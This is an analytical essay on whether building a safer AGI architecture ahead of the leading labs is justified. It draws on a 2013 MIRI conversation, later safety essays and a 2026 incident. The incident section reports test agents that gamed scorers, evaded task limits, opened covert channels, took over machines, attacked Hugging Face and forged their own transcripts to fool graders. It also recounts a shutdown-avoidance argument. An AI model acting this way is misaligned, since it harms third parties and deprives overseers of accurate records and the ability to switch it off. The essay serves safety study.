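# When building a safer AGI architecture before others would be justified

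## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The leading AI laboratories aim to build such systems. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI, expect these systems to be dangerous because of their basic design. They conclude that careful people should build a different kind of AGI and finish it first.

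In a hypothetical case, thirty engineers have studied the systems that the largest laboratories are training. They believe that within a few years one of these laboratories will have an AGI that pursues unintended goals, and that nobody will manage to stop or fix it. They propose a safe-architecture project, in which they would raise money to build their own AGI, using a design chosen for safety from the start, and have it running before the laboratories finish. A donor who hears this proposal has several separate things to check and needs a few terms to distinguish them.

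The engineers object to the laboratories' architecture, meaning the overall design of their AI systems, which covers the parts, how developers train them, how they fit together, and what decides the system's actions. Two systems can share components and still differ in architecture. Dario Amodei, then a biophysics post-doc and now head of the AI company Anthropic, raised a case of this kind in an October 2013 conversation at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) published an edited and paraphrased transcript. Amodei asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the institute, would use a general-purpose vision module in an AI he wanted to be safe, if Google sold one. Yudkowsky said he basically would, provided that people understood the learning algorithm fairly well and the module only formed beliefs about what it saw. He was nervous about components that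 choose actions, and most of all about components that choose how the system rewrites itself.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, explained "safe from the ground up" by comparison with autopilot software. A programmer who only wants to solve a problem with little effort can pick whatever structure gets there soonest, but one who writes an autopilot wants guarantees about what the software will and won't do, and usually needs a very different structure to get them. Muehlhauser expected the easiest and fastest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a kluge being something engineers have patched together until it works. He called the autopilot comparison imperfect. An autopilot doesn't rewrite its own code, and its makers can largely foresee the conditions it will fly in.

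Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A system can behave well in testing without being aligned. Yudkowsky's example was a system that pursues smiles. As long as it can only get smiles by making people happy, its developers see happy people and are content. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it stops making people happy, although it is still pursuing smiles. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science who also took part, found this kind of failure implausible.

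Three more terms describe the world around the project. The default path is the AGI that the leading developers would build if the thirty engineers did not pursue their project. Retrofitting that AGI means making it safe after its developers have designed it for performance, for example by training it further or putting checks on what it can do. The counterfactual is what would happen if the project did not exist. If a second careful team would have finished the same safe design two years later, and nothing terrible would have happened in between, then the first team made the design available two years earlier but did not prevent a catastrophe.

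### Three conditions

The project is needed only if three things are true together:

1. Others will build AGI.
2. Their design will be catastrophically unsafe, and nobody will be able to repair it in time.
3. Nothing except the project would prevent the harm.

"The need" is the name for all three at once. Someone who finds each of them likely can still find the need unlikely: at 70 per cent for each condition, assuming the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 34 per cent. (The 70 is there to show the multiplication. It is nobody's estimate.)

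The second condition has two parts, and an argument for the first does not establish the second. The online essay *Three Stories for How AGI Comes Before FAI* describes three ways an unsafe AGI could arrive before a safe one, with different consequences for repair. FAI stands for "Friendly AI", an older name for an AGI that helps people well.

In the "roadblock" story, a safe AGI requires some knowledge that an unsafe one doesn't, and developers reach AGI without that knowledge. According to the essay, anyone who tells this story must explain why the knowledge that suffices to build an AGI would not suffice to fix it. Pointing to the failures of present systems or imagining failures of future ones is not enough.

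In the "security" story, the developers don't notice that anything is wrong, much as a company ships software with a security hole. But the analogy also suggests that the problem could be easy to fix. An insecure program is often only a small change away from a secure one, and programmers can easily patch many common holes once somebody has found them. If AGI were like that, the default path could be unsafe but repairable, and the second half of the second condition would fail.

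The third story, "alchemy", is about developers who assemble an AGI from techniques that work for reasons they don't understand. The example, from a talk that Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht gave to a machine-learning conference in 2017, is batch normalisation, a step that engineers insert between the layers of a neural network to speed up training. They complained that the field had come to depend on it while knowing almost nothing about why it works so well. A deeper understanding might come only after the first AGI, as chemistry came after alchemy. But the essay's author also raises the possibility that an AGI made of unreliable parts might not work well enough to threaten anyone.

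The third condition is the broadest because many things could make it false, including a law, an agreement among developers to wait, a change of mind at the leading laboratory, or another team with a safe design of its own. Yudkowsky gave an example in the 2013 conversation. He said that if it came out that the National Security Agency had been running a big Friendly AI project and had got much further than his institute, his basic observation that people weren't working on the problem would be wrong. Other developers would still be on their way to AGI in that case, but the reason to think that one more project made the difference would be gone.

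### Four claims

People who argue about safe-architecture projects can mean any of four things:

1. The project is needed. All three conditions hold.
2. The project is possible. Some team could find a safe design, build it, and finish in time for it to matter.
3. The project would be justified if it were needed.
4. The project is justified now.

The need for a Friendly AI doesn't mean that a team can build one in time. Muehlhauser asked how a team at a non-profit organisation could build one before the rest of the world built an AGI, which he described as a common and quite reasonable objection. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't really process things in those terms; he saw the problem and tried to pull resources towards it. His answer addressed the need for the work, but not whether such a team could do it in time. Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, was more direct about the odds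 in a comment that *Three Stories for How AGI Comes Before FAI* quotes. He named the two most likely ways for a safety-conscious team to fail: it never reaches AGI, or it can easily tell that its system is misaligned but can't work out how to align it in any reasonable time.

The step from the third claim to the fourth is the easiest one to take without noticing. Suppose an engineer tells the staff of a hospital below an old dam that if the dam is about to burst, they would be right to move every patient out tonight, even though some of the frailest would die on the way. The staff can agree and still have no reason to evacuate, because the engineer has told them nothing about the state of the dam. To act, they need to know how likely it is to burst, whether the ambulances can get through, and how many patients the journey would kill. A decision to start a safe-architecture project needs the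 same kinds of information, including how much harm the attempt itself might do.

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, by Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala (January 2013), examined what they took to be the plan of the Singularity Institute, now MIRI: develop a perfect theory, then turn it into a safe AGI before anyone else builds an AGI. They thought a team without the safety constraint would probably win such a race. But they granted that the plan could be the right one, though with very poor odds of success, if it was certain that a "hard takeoff", a very fast climb to abilities far beyond the human, would follow soon after the first AGIs. This is a clear example from the real debate of a claim of the third kind. Fox and Sotala did not go on to make a claim of the fourth kind because, as they wrote, nobody knew whether the condition was true.

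They also compared the plan with another use of the same effort. They preferred a cruder measure with a 40 per cent chance of achieving 40 per cent safety to a 10 per cent chance of complete safety. The expected safety is 16 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that people kept bringing him ideas that they gave a 40 per cent chance of working and that he knew had none. If the same was true of the cruder measure, the 10 per cent chance of complete safety would be the better choice. Either way, the fourth claim depends on what else the same people and money could do, and a full assessment must also include the damage the project might cause.

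### Where the idea came from

The idea goes back at least to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design study that the Singularity Institute published. Most of it concerns the goal system of a benevolent AI. In the last chapter, which is about policy, Yudkowsky rejected the two obvious alternatives to building such an AI.

The first was regulation. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI, and he expected legislators to settle on crude rules like Asimov's laws of robotics. The second was "relinquishment", the computer scientist Bill Joy's (2000) proposal that humanity give up certain dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky thought this assumed a unity that humanity doesn't have. As computing power grew, AI would come within reach of a non-compliant state, then a faction, and eventually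 a lone hacker in a basement. That left what he called selective support, which meant choosing the technology you want and trying to speed it up. The institute had therefore launched its own Friendly AI project. It was also trying to persuade other AI projects to adopt its ideas, a part of the plan that did not depend on the institute finishing first.

The race in that text differs somewhat from the one people argue about now, because Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to arrive before other technologies, especially nanotechnology. He worried less about careless AI projects. He expected the safety work to take at most a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of the AI, so a rival would gain little by skipping it. He made an exception for a world with vastly more computing power than AI required. There, a team could breed an AI by directed evolution instead of designing it, safety would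 become the largest part of the work, and a project that skimped on it would win. He thought humanity might survive that situation with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

Twelve years later he called the 2001 study horrible, and he had become more pessimistic about everyone else. Civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own and he did not expect it to start, "so our mission: just go do it". He said the safe AGI did not have to come out of "MIRI's basement", but it did have to come from a project that had worked from the beginning with far more concern than he saw in the field. He had never had much hope of giving a careless project results at the last minute that would make its AI safe.

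His guests disagreed with much of this. Steinhardt and Amodei doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up, an early form of the dispute over retrofitting. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to the timing. According to the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) released with the transcript, he thought researchers would best solve many of the hardest problems later, with help from more advanced AI. Yudkowsky replied that once the tools are much better, there may be no time left to use them.

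MIRI has since turned towards policy and public outreach, as Malo Bourgon explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. One reader welcomed the change, arguing that if alignment research can't go faster, work on AI capabilities has to go slower. The best-known project still pursuing a different design is LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build non-agentic AI, meaning AI that predicts or explains and has no goals of its own in the world. Two groups oppose this approach. Some researchers at the large laboratories expect to make their existing designs safe enough, so they deny the second condition. Campaigners for a halt may fully accept the second condition, but they want to make the first one false.

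## Whether unsafe AGI could be repaired after it is built

Researchers at the large laboratories who expect to make their existing designs safe enough are relying on repair. Even if their first AGI came out of training with dangerous flaws, the second condition would fail if someone fixed those flaws before they caused catastrophic harm.

Further training changes the system itself, while controls monitor or confine it from outside. Examples of controls are a second program that watches what the system does and a sandbox, which is an isolated computer from which the system shouldn't be able to reach anything else. The older arguments about retrofitting are mostly about changing the system. Much of the evidence from 2026 is about controls, so it is less directly relevant to those arguments.

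### The argument of October 2013

In the conversation that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky conceded that a safe AI could use parts from almost anywhere if it could check their output. The clearest case is a theorem-prover, because the AI can verify a proof whatever produced it, unless the producer is a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its sandbox. He thought that engineers who started with a safe design could use whatever worked in some places within it. But he doubted that they could start with a large collection of working parts and add safety afterward. They could perhaps reuse some of those parts in a safe AI, but probably couldn't impose a safe design on the whole collection.

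Amodei asked at what level engineers who stack eighty modules like Lego bricks have to think about the system's overall goals. Yudkowsky pointed again to the parts that choose actions and rewrite the system, since an error there can change the system's purpose at the next rewrite.

He also doubted that testing could make up for the wrong design. If every draw from a barrel came from the same mix and no draw affected the next, then after 1,000 draws without a failure he would trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, gives 1/(n + 2) after n clean draws, or 1 in 1,002.) But 10,000 runs in a simulation and one run in the real world are draws from different barrels, and so are the tests of a weak system and the behaviour of the much more powerful system it later becomes.

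Self-modification makes this worse, because every rewrite could distort the system's goals. If, for illustration, each rewrite had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of the goals surviving 100 rewrites would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something close to a proof at the core of self-modification, so that the risk didn't accumulate, though the system's reasoning about the outside world could stay probabilistic.

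Steinhardt answered that even weak systems face constant change, so an architecture that can't cope with it would fail before reaching even sub-human intelligence, and any that reaches AGI will already be robust. This is a good reply about competence, because a robot's makers notice when it falls over on a new floor. Yudkowsky answered that goals are different, because "reality bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong values. A system that believes things fall upwards makes bad predictions and is discarded. If a fault changes a tenth of what a system values, the system has no evidence that anything is wrong, even though the other nine tenths are intact.

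Steinhardt wasn't convinced that values are so special. He argued that if developers get the "meta-utility function" (the rule by which the system works out what it should value) right, values become one more thing for the system to learn about the world, and a fault that damages them could damage its other beliefs too. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule was needed, but he estimated that finding it was only 10 per cent of the work. The other 90 per cent was building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the AI improved itself. Amodei suggested that most potentially world-ending AIs might first fail because of false beliefs about the world, in which case being safe and working at all would tend to go together. Yudkowsky replied that an AI must work to be safe but can work without being safe.

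The difference between beliefs and values seems real, but it shows only that a system won't correct its own values. Its developers still can if they see the error, which is why Amodei called transparency the linchpin of the whole debate. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought.

Yudkowsky wasn't hopeful that an unsafe AGI could be repaired after it was built. In his example, people ask an AI to design a facility that makes a cure for malaria. The plans include the seed of a second, unconstrained AI, labeled something like "malaria curing efficiency modulator", with an explanation too long for anyone to follow. Amodei thought developers would catch this by asking the system to predict what would happen with and without the odd component, since the two predictions would differ.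 Yudkowsky also thought AI researchers put performance first, finding an algorithm that works before they try to understand it, and using it anyway if understanding it is hard. Steinhardt thought that getting an algorithm to work and understanding it were interleaved, because nobody can get a complicated program to work without debugging it. Karnofsky separated the question of how hard transparency would be from the question of how much people would work on it by default, and the second turned out to matter a good deal in 2026.

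Steinhardt's own position was that the more technical safety research people have done, the later in development they can add safety. Building it in from the start takes the least research but much more outreach. On this view, whether an unsafe AGI could be repaired depends on how much safety research exists when it arrives, so a donor could improve the odds of repair by funding that research rather than a new architecture.

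Karnofsky was more in favor of waiting. He said the right laboratory is one where "you're able to poke your AI", rather than pure theory. He thought the problem would still be hard, but that the odds of success without better tools were basically zero, so people had to get the tools first. He also thought the problem was too big for one small team, and wanted it to become a field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would find that more attractive if he could picture how everyone could know how to build a safe AGI when nobody had known how to build any AGI five years earlier.

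### How the flaw got there

The prospects for repair also depend on what went wrong. In the roadblock story from John Maxwell's *Three Stories for How AGI Comes Before FAI* (2019), researchers lack some of the knowledge needed for safety, and repair depends largely on when they can get it. They can prepare the repair beforehand if that knowledge has little to do with how the AGI works, but if they can get it only by studying AGI, they can't start the repair until the danger has already begun. For this case, Maxwell suggested that researchers work out in advance how they would build a safe system from whichever techniques mature first. He counted Paul Christiano's "IDA" framework as a contingency plan of this kind, for a world in which machines have become much better at learning by imitation.

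The security scenario, in which nobody notices the flaw, is more hopeful because the patch may be small. A commenter added that software stays tolerably secure because companies are ready to patch holes when people find them. That only works if people survive the first exploit. Maxwell also doubted anyone's intuitions about which designs would be easy to secure. He cited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition requires long practice in a regular environment. Nobody has had practice securing an AGI. This is equally a reason to doubt laboratories that are confident they can patch their systems and the thirty engineers who are confident theirs will be easier to secure.

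Repair looks hardest in the alchemy story, because an AGI made of parts nobody understands might fail in ways that are hard even to describe. People would also disagree about whether the system was reliable enough, and the most optimistic group might go ahead on its own. A commenter thought Maxwell was too optimistic in suggesting that such an AGI might be too weak to threaten anyone. A system might have one module for beliefs, one for planning and one that defines the reward, each improved until it is good enough. The system would then have a reason to upgrade the first two and preserve the third, so it would get better and better at pursuing a reward whose definition was only roughly right. Yudkowsky's smiling faces example illustrates the same problem. The commenter proposed testing this by learning a reward function with a weak algorithm, swapping in a much stronger one, and seeing what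 happens.

### Designs that nobody can fix

In *On unfixably unsafe AGI architectures* (2020), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers an extreme version of the roadblock. He calls an AGI unfixable if making it safe would mean backtracking a long way and taking a different path to AGI, or if no safer architecture exists. In his example, a system has an internal concept of doing what its human overseer would want. As the system learns about people and reflects, the concept shifts until it no longer matches what the overseer wants. Byrnes writes "Maybe, maybe not" about whether developers could fix this without changing their approach. He describes what would follow from an unfixable design but claims only that nobody can rule one out, so the essay offers very little help in estimating how likely one is.

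What would follow is bad if certain other things are also true. The arguments that the system is unfixable might be complex and uncertain, so that plenty of people have a plausible idea for a fix and no critic can prove them wrong. There might be no safe, easy way to test a fix. In the running example, a remedy could merely postpone the shift in goals until the system had learned more, and a test that ended before then would look like a success. And the safer architecture might be many years of work away. This last point depends on how early the two paths split. If they split late, engineers can keep most of the code. If they split early, they have to start again. (Byrnes adds a fourth circumstance, that running the AGI takes very little work, which makes it hard to stop people trying.)

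Byrnes argued against the idea that smaller accidents would give enough warning. In his story, the accidents get worse while a few people keep trying to fix the unfixable system, convinced that this is the only way to get the catastrophe under control. One commenter instead expected the first accident to be the last.

In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* (2023), Byrnes addresses a view much like Karnofsky's, that safety researchers will do better work later because they'll know more about how AGI works. He grants that some of the work has to wait, since nobody can check an AGI's source code before it exists. But the later researchers will be in a severe hurry if somebody less careful is close behind them, and hiring ten times as many people won't make most things happen ten times as fast. It takes years to clear up confused concepts and then persuade a field of the result, and complex tools take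 time to build, test and debug.

Researchers might clearly identify a safety problem in an early AGI and still be unable to fix it. They might catch the system deceiving them and apply a fix that only makes it better at hiding its deception. Or they might find that the whole approach is wrong and that they have no time to rebuild.

The best reply to the point about time came from a commenter who expected AI systems to do much of the research themselves. If three companies have the strongest models and one of them mostly cares about safety, about a third of the automated research might go to safety. If there are eight such companies two years later and the newcomers don't care much about safety, the share might fall to an eighth, so waiting could make things worse. The commenter acknowledged that this depends on AI systems being able to do useful safety research before they become AGI, and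 said that new theoretical ideas, for example about deception, might require incredibly smart models. Another commenter agreed with Byrnes because safety research seems to depend on insights that arrive one after another, though if machine learning had stopped at its 2007 level, safety research would eventually have stalled too.

### July 2026

Real systems provided some evidence in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It is awkward to describe what happened without words like "try" and "believe", so this section uses them as shorthand, as Bengio does in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026). He argues that trial-and-error training leaves a system acting as though it were pursuing the things that earned it reward, and his argument does not depend on the system having experiences.

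The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its products have, to measure the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those may be impossible. Most of the trouble came from a model that OpenAI used only for internal research, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol.

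OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. But they all had access to one service for installing software packages, and an agent stuck on its task used it to leave a request for help, which other agents found. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board, and about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three investigators work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, a safety research group.

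Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags they hadn't earned, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the scorer or learn how it worked. The attack grew out of that effort. OpenAI's scorer never checked the transcripts, and many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found flags that would have passed.

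Two details support Yudkowsky. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the message board took the models outside the conditions in which it usually trains them. OpenAI had also trained the models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks they improvised other channels because that training carried over to places where nobody wanted cooperation. This change in conditions was much smaller than the jump to superintelligence would be.

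The training also rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their tasks. OpenAI had asked one agent to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. The agent found a flaw in the setup, copied the hidden original and earned a positive reward. Another had to make a social media post carry a particular time, on a page with no way to set it. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward. The training process marked neither episode as an error. OpenAI later reviewed the run and found that this kind of probing increased as training went on. Yudkowsky said that reality doesn't correct a wrong value, and here the scoring system made the wrong behaviour more common.

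However, his contrast between beliefs and values needs a qualification. The agents held an ordinary false belief about the scorer for days because they never received the evidence that would have corrected it.

Some of the evidence also supports Amodei's side. The agents reasoned in readable text before they acted, and they wrote openly about cheating and deception. One noted that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Karnofsky had asked in 2013 how much people would bother with transparency by default. In this case, OpenAI had a workable form of it but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of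 GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

It is unclear how long readable reasoning will last as a safeguard. Wijk and colleagues found that agents extensively researched how to forge or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated contained successful forgeries, all small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. It also says that the agents were trying to fool the automated graders, with little sign of attempts against human reviewers. These findings don't show whether a stronger system that tried to deceive human reviewers would succeed.

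### What counts as a repair

OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure it should not touch. When OpenAI added the system prompt and surrounding software that its products use, the rate fell by more than a factor of 100. A second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each of the records OpenAI tried it on. These results are preliminary and come from the company's own experiments, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the behaviour came from how OpenAI had set up the test and that fairly simple measures would reduce it.

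A 100-fold reduction may not be enough to prevent a rare catastrophe. If it applied directly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined, though this is a rough estimate because OpenAI's figure measures something slightly different. One agent was enough to start the message board. A developer that ran 100 times as many agents would also cancel out the reduction.

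The essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that the company describes measures like these as reducing misalignment when they only mitigate its symptoms. The objection is fair, because a model that attacks other people's servers unless its prompt discourages it still has whatever disposition its training gave it. That may not matter much for a product that people use under supervision, but it matters a lot for an AGI that meets situations its prompt doesn't cover.

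OpenAI also plans to change the dispositions. It is building graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping, along with training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions over long tasks. It has also promised thresholds for intervening in a training run when misbehaviour becomes serious. It had no results for any of these measures when it announced them on 26 August. Nobody outside OpenAI had checked the plans either, because its remedies were out of scope for Wijk and colleagues. METR has since argued that a full investigation of such an incident should examine whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

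To contain the danger, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and stopped all training and use of it and of the models derived from it. The lessons may well go into the next model, which would count in favour of Karnofsky's laboratory, since nobody working from pure theory in 2013 would have thought of a message board inside a package manager. But no one has yet shown that these habits can be removed from a model without making it less capable.

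### Bad tasks or a bad recipe

Whether the planned training will work depends on why the agents misbehaved, and there are two plausible explanations. The narrower one is that OpenAI gave its models impossible tasks and faulty training environments, which taught them to misbehave. The data fit this explanation fairly well. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents read the board and declined to take part. If this explanation is right, the flaw fits Maxwell's security story, and OpenAI can fix it by repairing the environments and rewarding models that stop.

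Bengio traces misbehaviour to how AI models are trained. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which people produced with goals in mind, so the model picks up patterns that serve those goals. Then they train it by trial and error to reason, to act, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of. The resulting system searches for actions likely to achieve its goals, including some that nobody specified, and larger models trained for longer search better. Raters can be wrong or fooled, so their approval is a poor measure of what people want. Bengio expects misbehaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow unless developers revisit the principles by which they train their most advanced models, and he proposes a different training framework.

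Steinhardt said in 2013 that people would have strong incentives to get AI goals right even before superhuman AI existed. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt couldn't name anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that no one would be working on it thirty years later either. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about the effort, since training on human approval is now routine. It is still unclear whether this training teaches a model what people want or only what they approve of, which is the question he and Steinhardt were arguing about.

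Bengio calls his explanations hypotheses, and the July evidence doesn't settle which of the two accounts is right. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks (unintended ways of earning the reward) it has observed, but that some still slip through, especially as tasks become more complex and models more capable. The remaining hacks could be a backlog, as a defender of the narrow account might argue, or they could be what Bengio's theory predicts. The models OpenAI trains with its new methods would be better evidence. If they stop cheating in the old ways but find worse new ones, that would support the broad account. If new kinds of cheating become rarer as the models get stronger, the broad account would be much less convincing, and the engineers would lose much of their reason for wanting another architecture.

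### Repair in time

The second condition also has a time limit. The first post on a message board in OpenAI's package service dates from 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet without permission, but the people who later handled the security response didn't know what this meant. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI's security team blocked one route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. By 8 July agents had a new board. OpenAI connected its own agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and shut the model down on 25 July, 74 days after the first post.

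The repair of early July is close to what Byrnes feared. Competent people fixed the faults they could see, but the underlying behaviour remained, and within days the agents found another way round. OpenAI's final response was much more serious. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to safety work, at what it describes as significant cost. So a warning can change what a large developer does, at least for a while. One of the three investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

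For someone weighing the thirty engineers' proposal, this is fairly good evidence that current methods would give a first AGI dangerous flaws, but much weaker evidence that nobody could repair them. When the developer looked for the causes, it found them, and controls that took little effort made a large difference. But it had time to look because it could switch the model off, and every repair described so far depends on being able to do that.

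Yudkowsky had posed this as an open problem in 2013. Take an agent that wants to build the highest possible stack of red blocks. If someone shuts it down, the stack ends up lower, so the agent has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Steinhardt proposed a rule that ends the program whenever a certain input arrives. Yudkowsky objected that the rule was a property of the machine, not of the mind running on it, and that the mind would build itself a new machine without the rule as soon as it could. Steinhardt agreed that the hard version was a real problem but thought that researchers would have to solve several other problems first. Without a solution, developers have to finish any repair while the system is still too weak to stop them.

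## Whether others would build it anyway and nothing else would stop them

How long developers have to repair a dangerous AGI depends on when AGI arrives and whether anyone slows it down. Both also matter for the first condition of the need, that others will build AGI, and for the third, that nothing except the project would prevent the harm.

### When others might build it

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives very roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

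The institute counts a system as AGI only if it beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that could do most intellectual work as well as ordinary people would fall well short of that, so it should arrive earlier.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). This is a company's target and covers only one occupation, though AI that does AI research could speed up the automation of other work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, looks at the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which would multiply it by 40 to 64 in two years. But no particular task length amounts to AGI, so predicting a date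 from this trend requires a further guess.

These dates also change. The physicist Max Tegmark noted in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the forecast for "weak AGI" on the prediction site Metaculus had dropped to 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028.

So the first condition probably holds if nobody intervenes, but AGI could be anywhere from a few years to several decades away. The date affects both the project and its alternatives. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the thirty engineers need eight years to build their system and governments need fifteen to agree on a treaty and enforce it. If AGI is due in five years, neither will be ready. If it is due in twenty, the treaty can prevent it and the project isn't needed. The project is needed and can be finished in time only if AGI is due between eight and fifteen years from now. A short enough forecast is therefore a reason to think the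 project will fail, although people often cite short forecasts as a reason to start at once.

### Who would have to cooperate

Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) sorted the possible remedies by how many people must cooperate for them to work. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs support from most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or legislature. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place.

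On this scheme, the relinquishment that Yudkowsky had rejected in 2001 needs unanimity, which he considered impossible. Slowing a technology down needs a majority, which he considered difficult, while speeding one up is a local strategy. A safe-architecture project is therefore also local, and that is much of its appeal. Yudkowsky pointed out that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than changing global politics. He also warned that history books mostly record the political movements that succeeded.

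The price comparison is out of date. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A small project might not need that much, but it can no longer assume that a hundred million dollars is enough to compete.

Which strategies can work depends on what AI systems turn out to be able to do. If early AIs can't do catastrophic damage, and a majority of safe AIs can protect people from an unsafe minority, then a majoritarian strategy is enough. Governments could make researchers report their safety methods and penalise those whose systems cause harm. But if the first AI to pass some threshold could destroy humanity if unsafe, or prevent any later AI from doing so if safe, the outcome depends on who gets there first. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect. He planned for this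 case because he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, though he admitted he had no precise calculation to support that view. If no jump came, he expected to be able to switch to a majoritarian strategy.

In his worst case, any one AI could destroy humanity and no safe AI could stop people from building more of them. He compared this to dealing from a deck of cards, where the ace of clubs turns up sooner or later. He thought AIs built to stay below a fixed level of ability would also make no difference to the outcome unless they could defeat the unlimited ones or keep people from building them.

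The thirty engineers would not prevent the harm from an unsafe AGI just by building a safe one. Their AGI would also have to restrain the unsafe system, help people defend themselves against it, or persuade its makers to switch to the safer architecture. Anyone who believes that only the project would prevent the harm must also believe that it would do one of these things.

Unanimity may be slightly less hopeless than it was in 2008. Yudkowsky was thinking of AI researchers everywhere, whereas in September 2026 the leaders of six of the most important American AI companies signed the same document at the White House. Agreement among six companies is easier to imagine than agreement among thousands of laboratories. But the six included no Chinese developer, and more developers will have to agree if training becomes cheaper.

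### A prediction from 2013

Yudkowsky wrote in the 2008 chapter that the idea of Friendly AI was missing from the field, not just unpopular or unfunded. Five years later, in the conversation that MIRI transcribed, he described a theory he didn't share, that everyone would take the danger seriously after a "watershed moment" when people agreed that AI was imminent. Amodei said he had offered that theory himself. Karnofsky said it was "maybe true", though he didn't think it was the only way for things to improve. Yudkowsky said he simply assumed that what he was seeing would continue.

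They also disagreed about governments. Karnofsky hypothesised that serious cooperation tends to follow once people recognise a technology as dangerous. He didn't think it was that hard to get powerful people to support caution once somebody had raised the national security implications. Yudkowsky ranked dangers by how easy they are to understand, from asteroids to global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and finally AI. He thought governments stopped understanding the dangers somewhere between engineered viruses and nanotechnology. He didn't expect a series of AI disasters, each larger than the last, that people could plot on neat charts, but he would have been much more hopeful if he had.

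By the end of July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* later put the number above 1,200. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. The signatories believe that their companies are close to automating AI research and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but do not ask for the slowdown itself.

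Amodei went further on 12 September. As Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* recounts, he argued in an essay that the industry should deliberately slow its progress when safeguards can't keep up. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, founder of xAI, agreed with him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path. In 2023 Amodei hadn't thought a slowdown made much sense, because models were then too weak to act coherently on their own or to carry out serious deception or cyberattacks.

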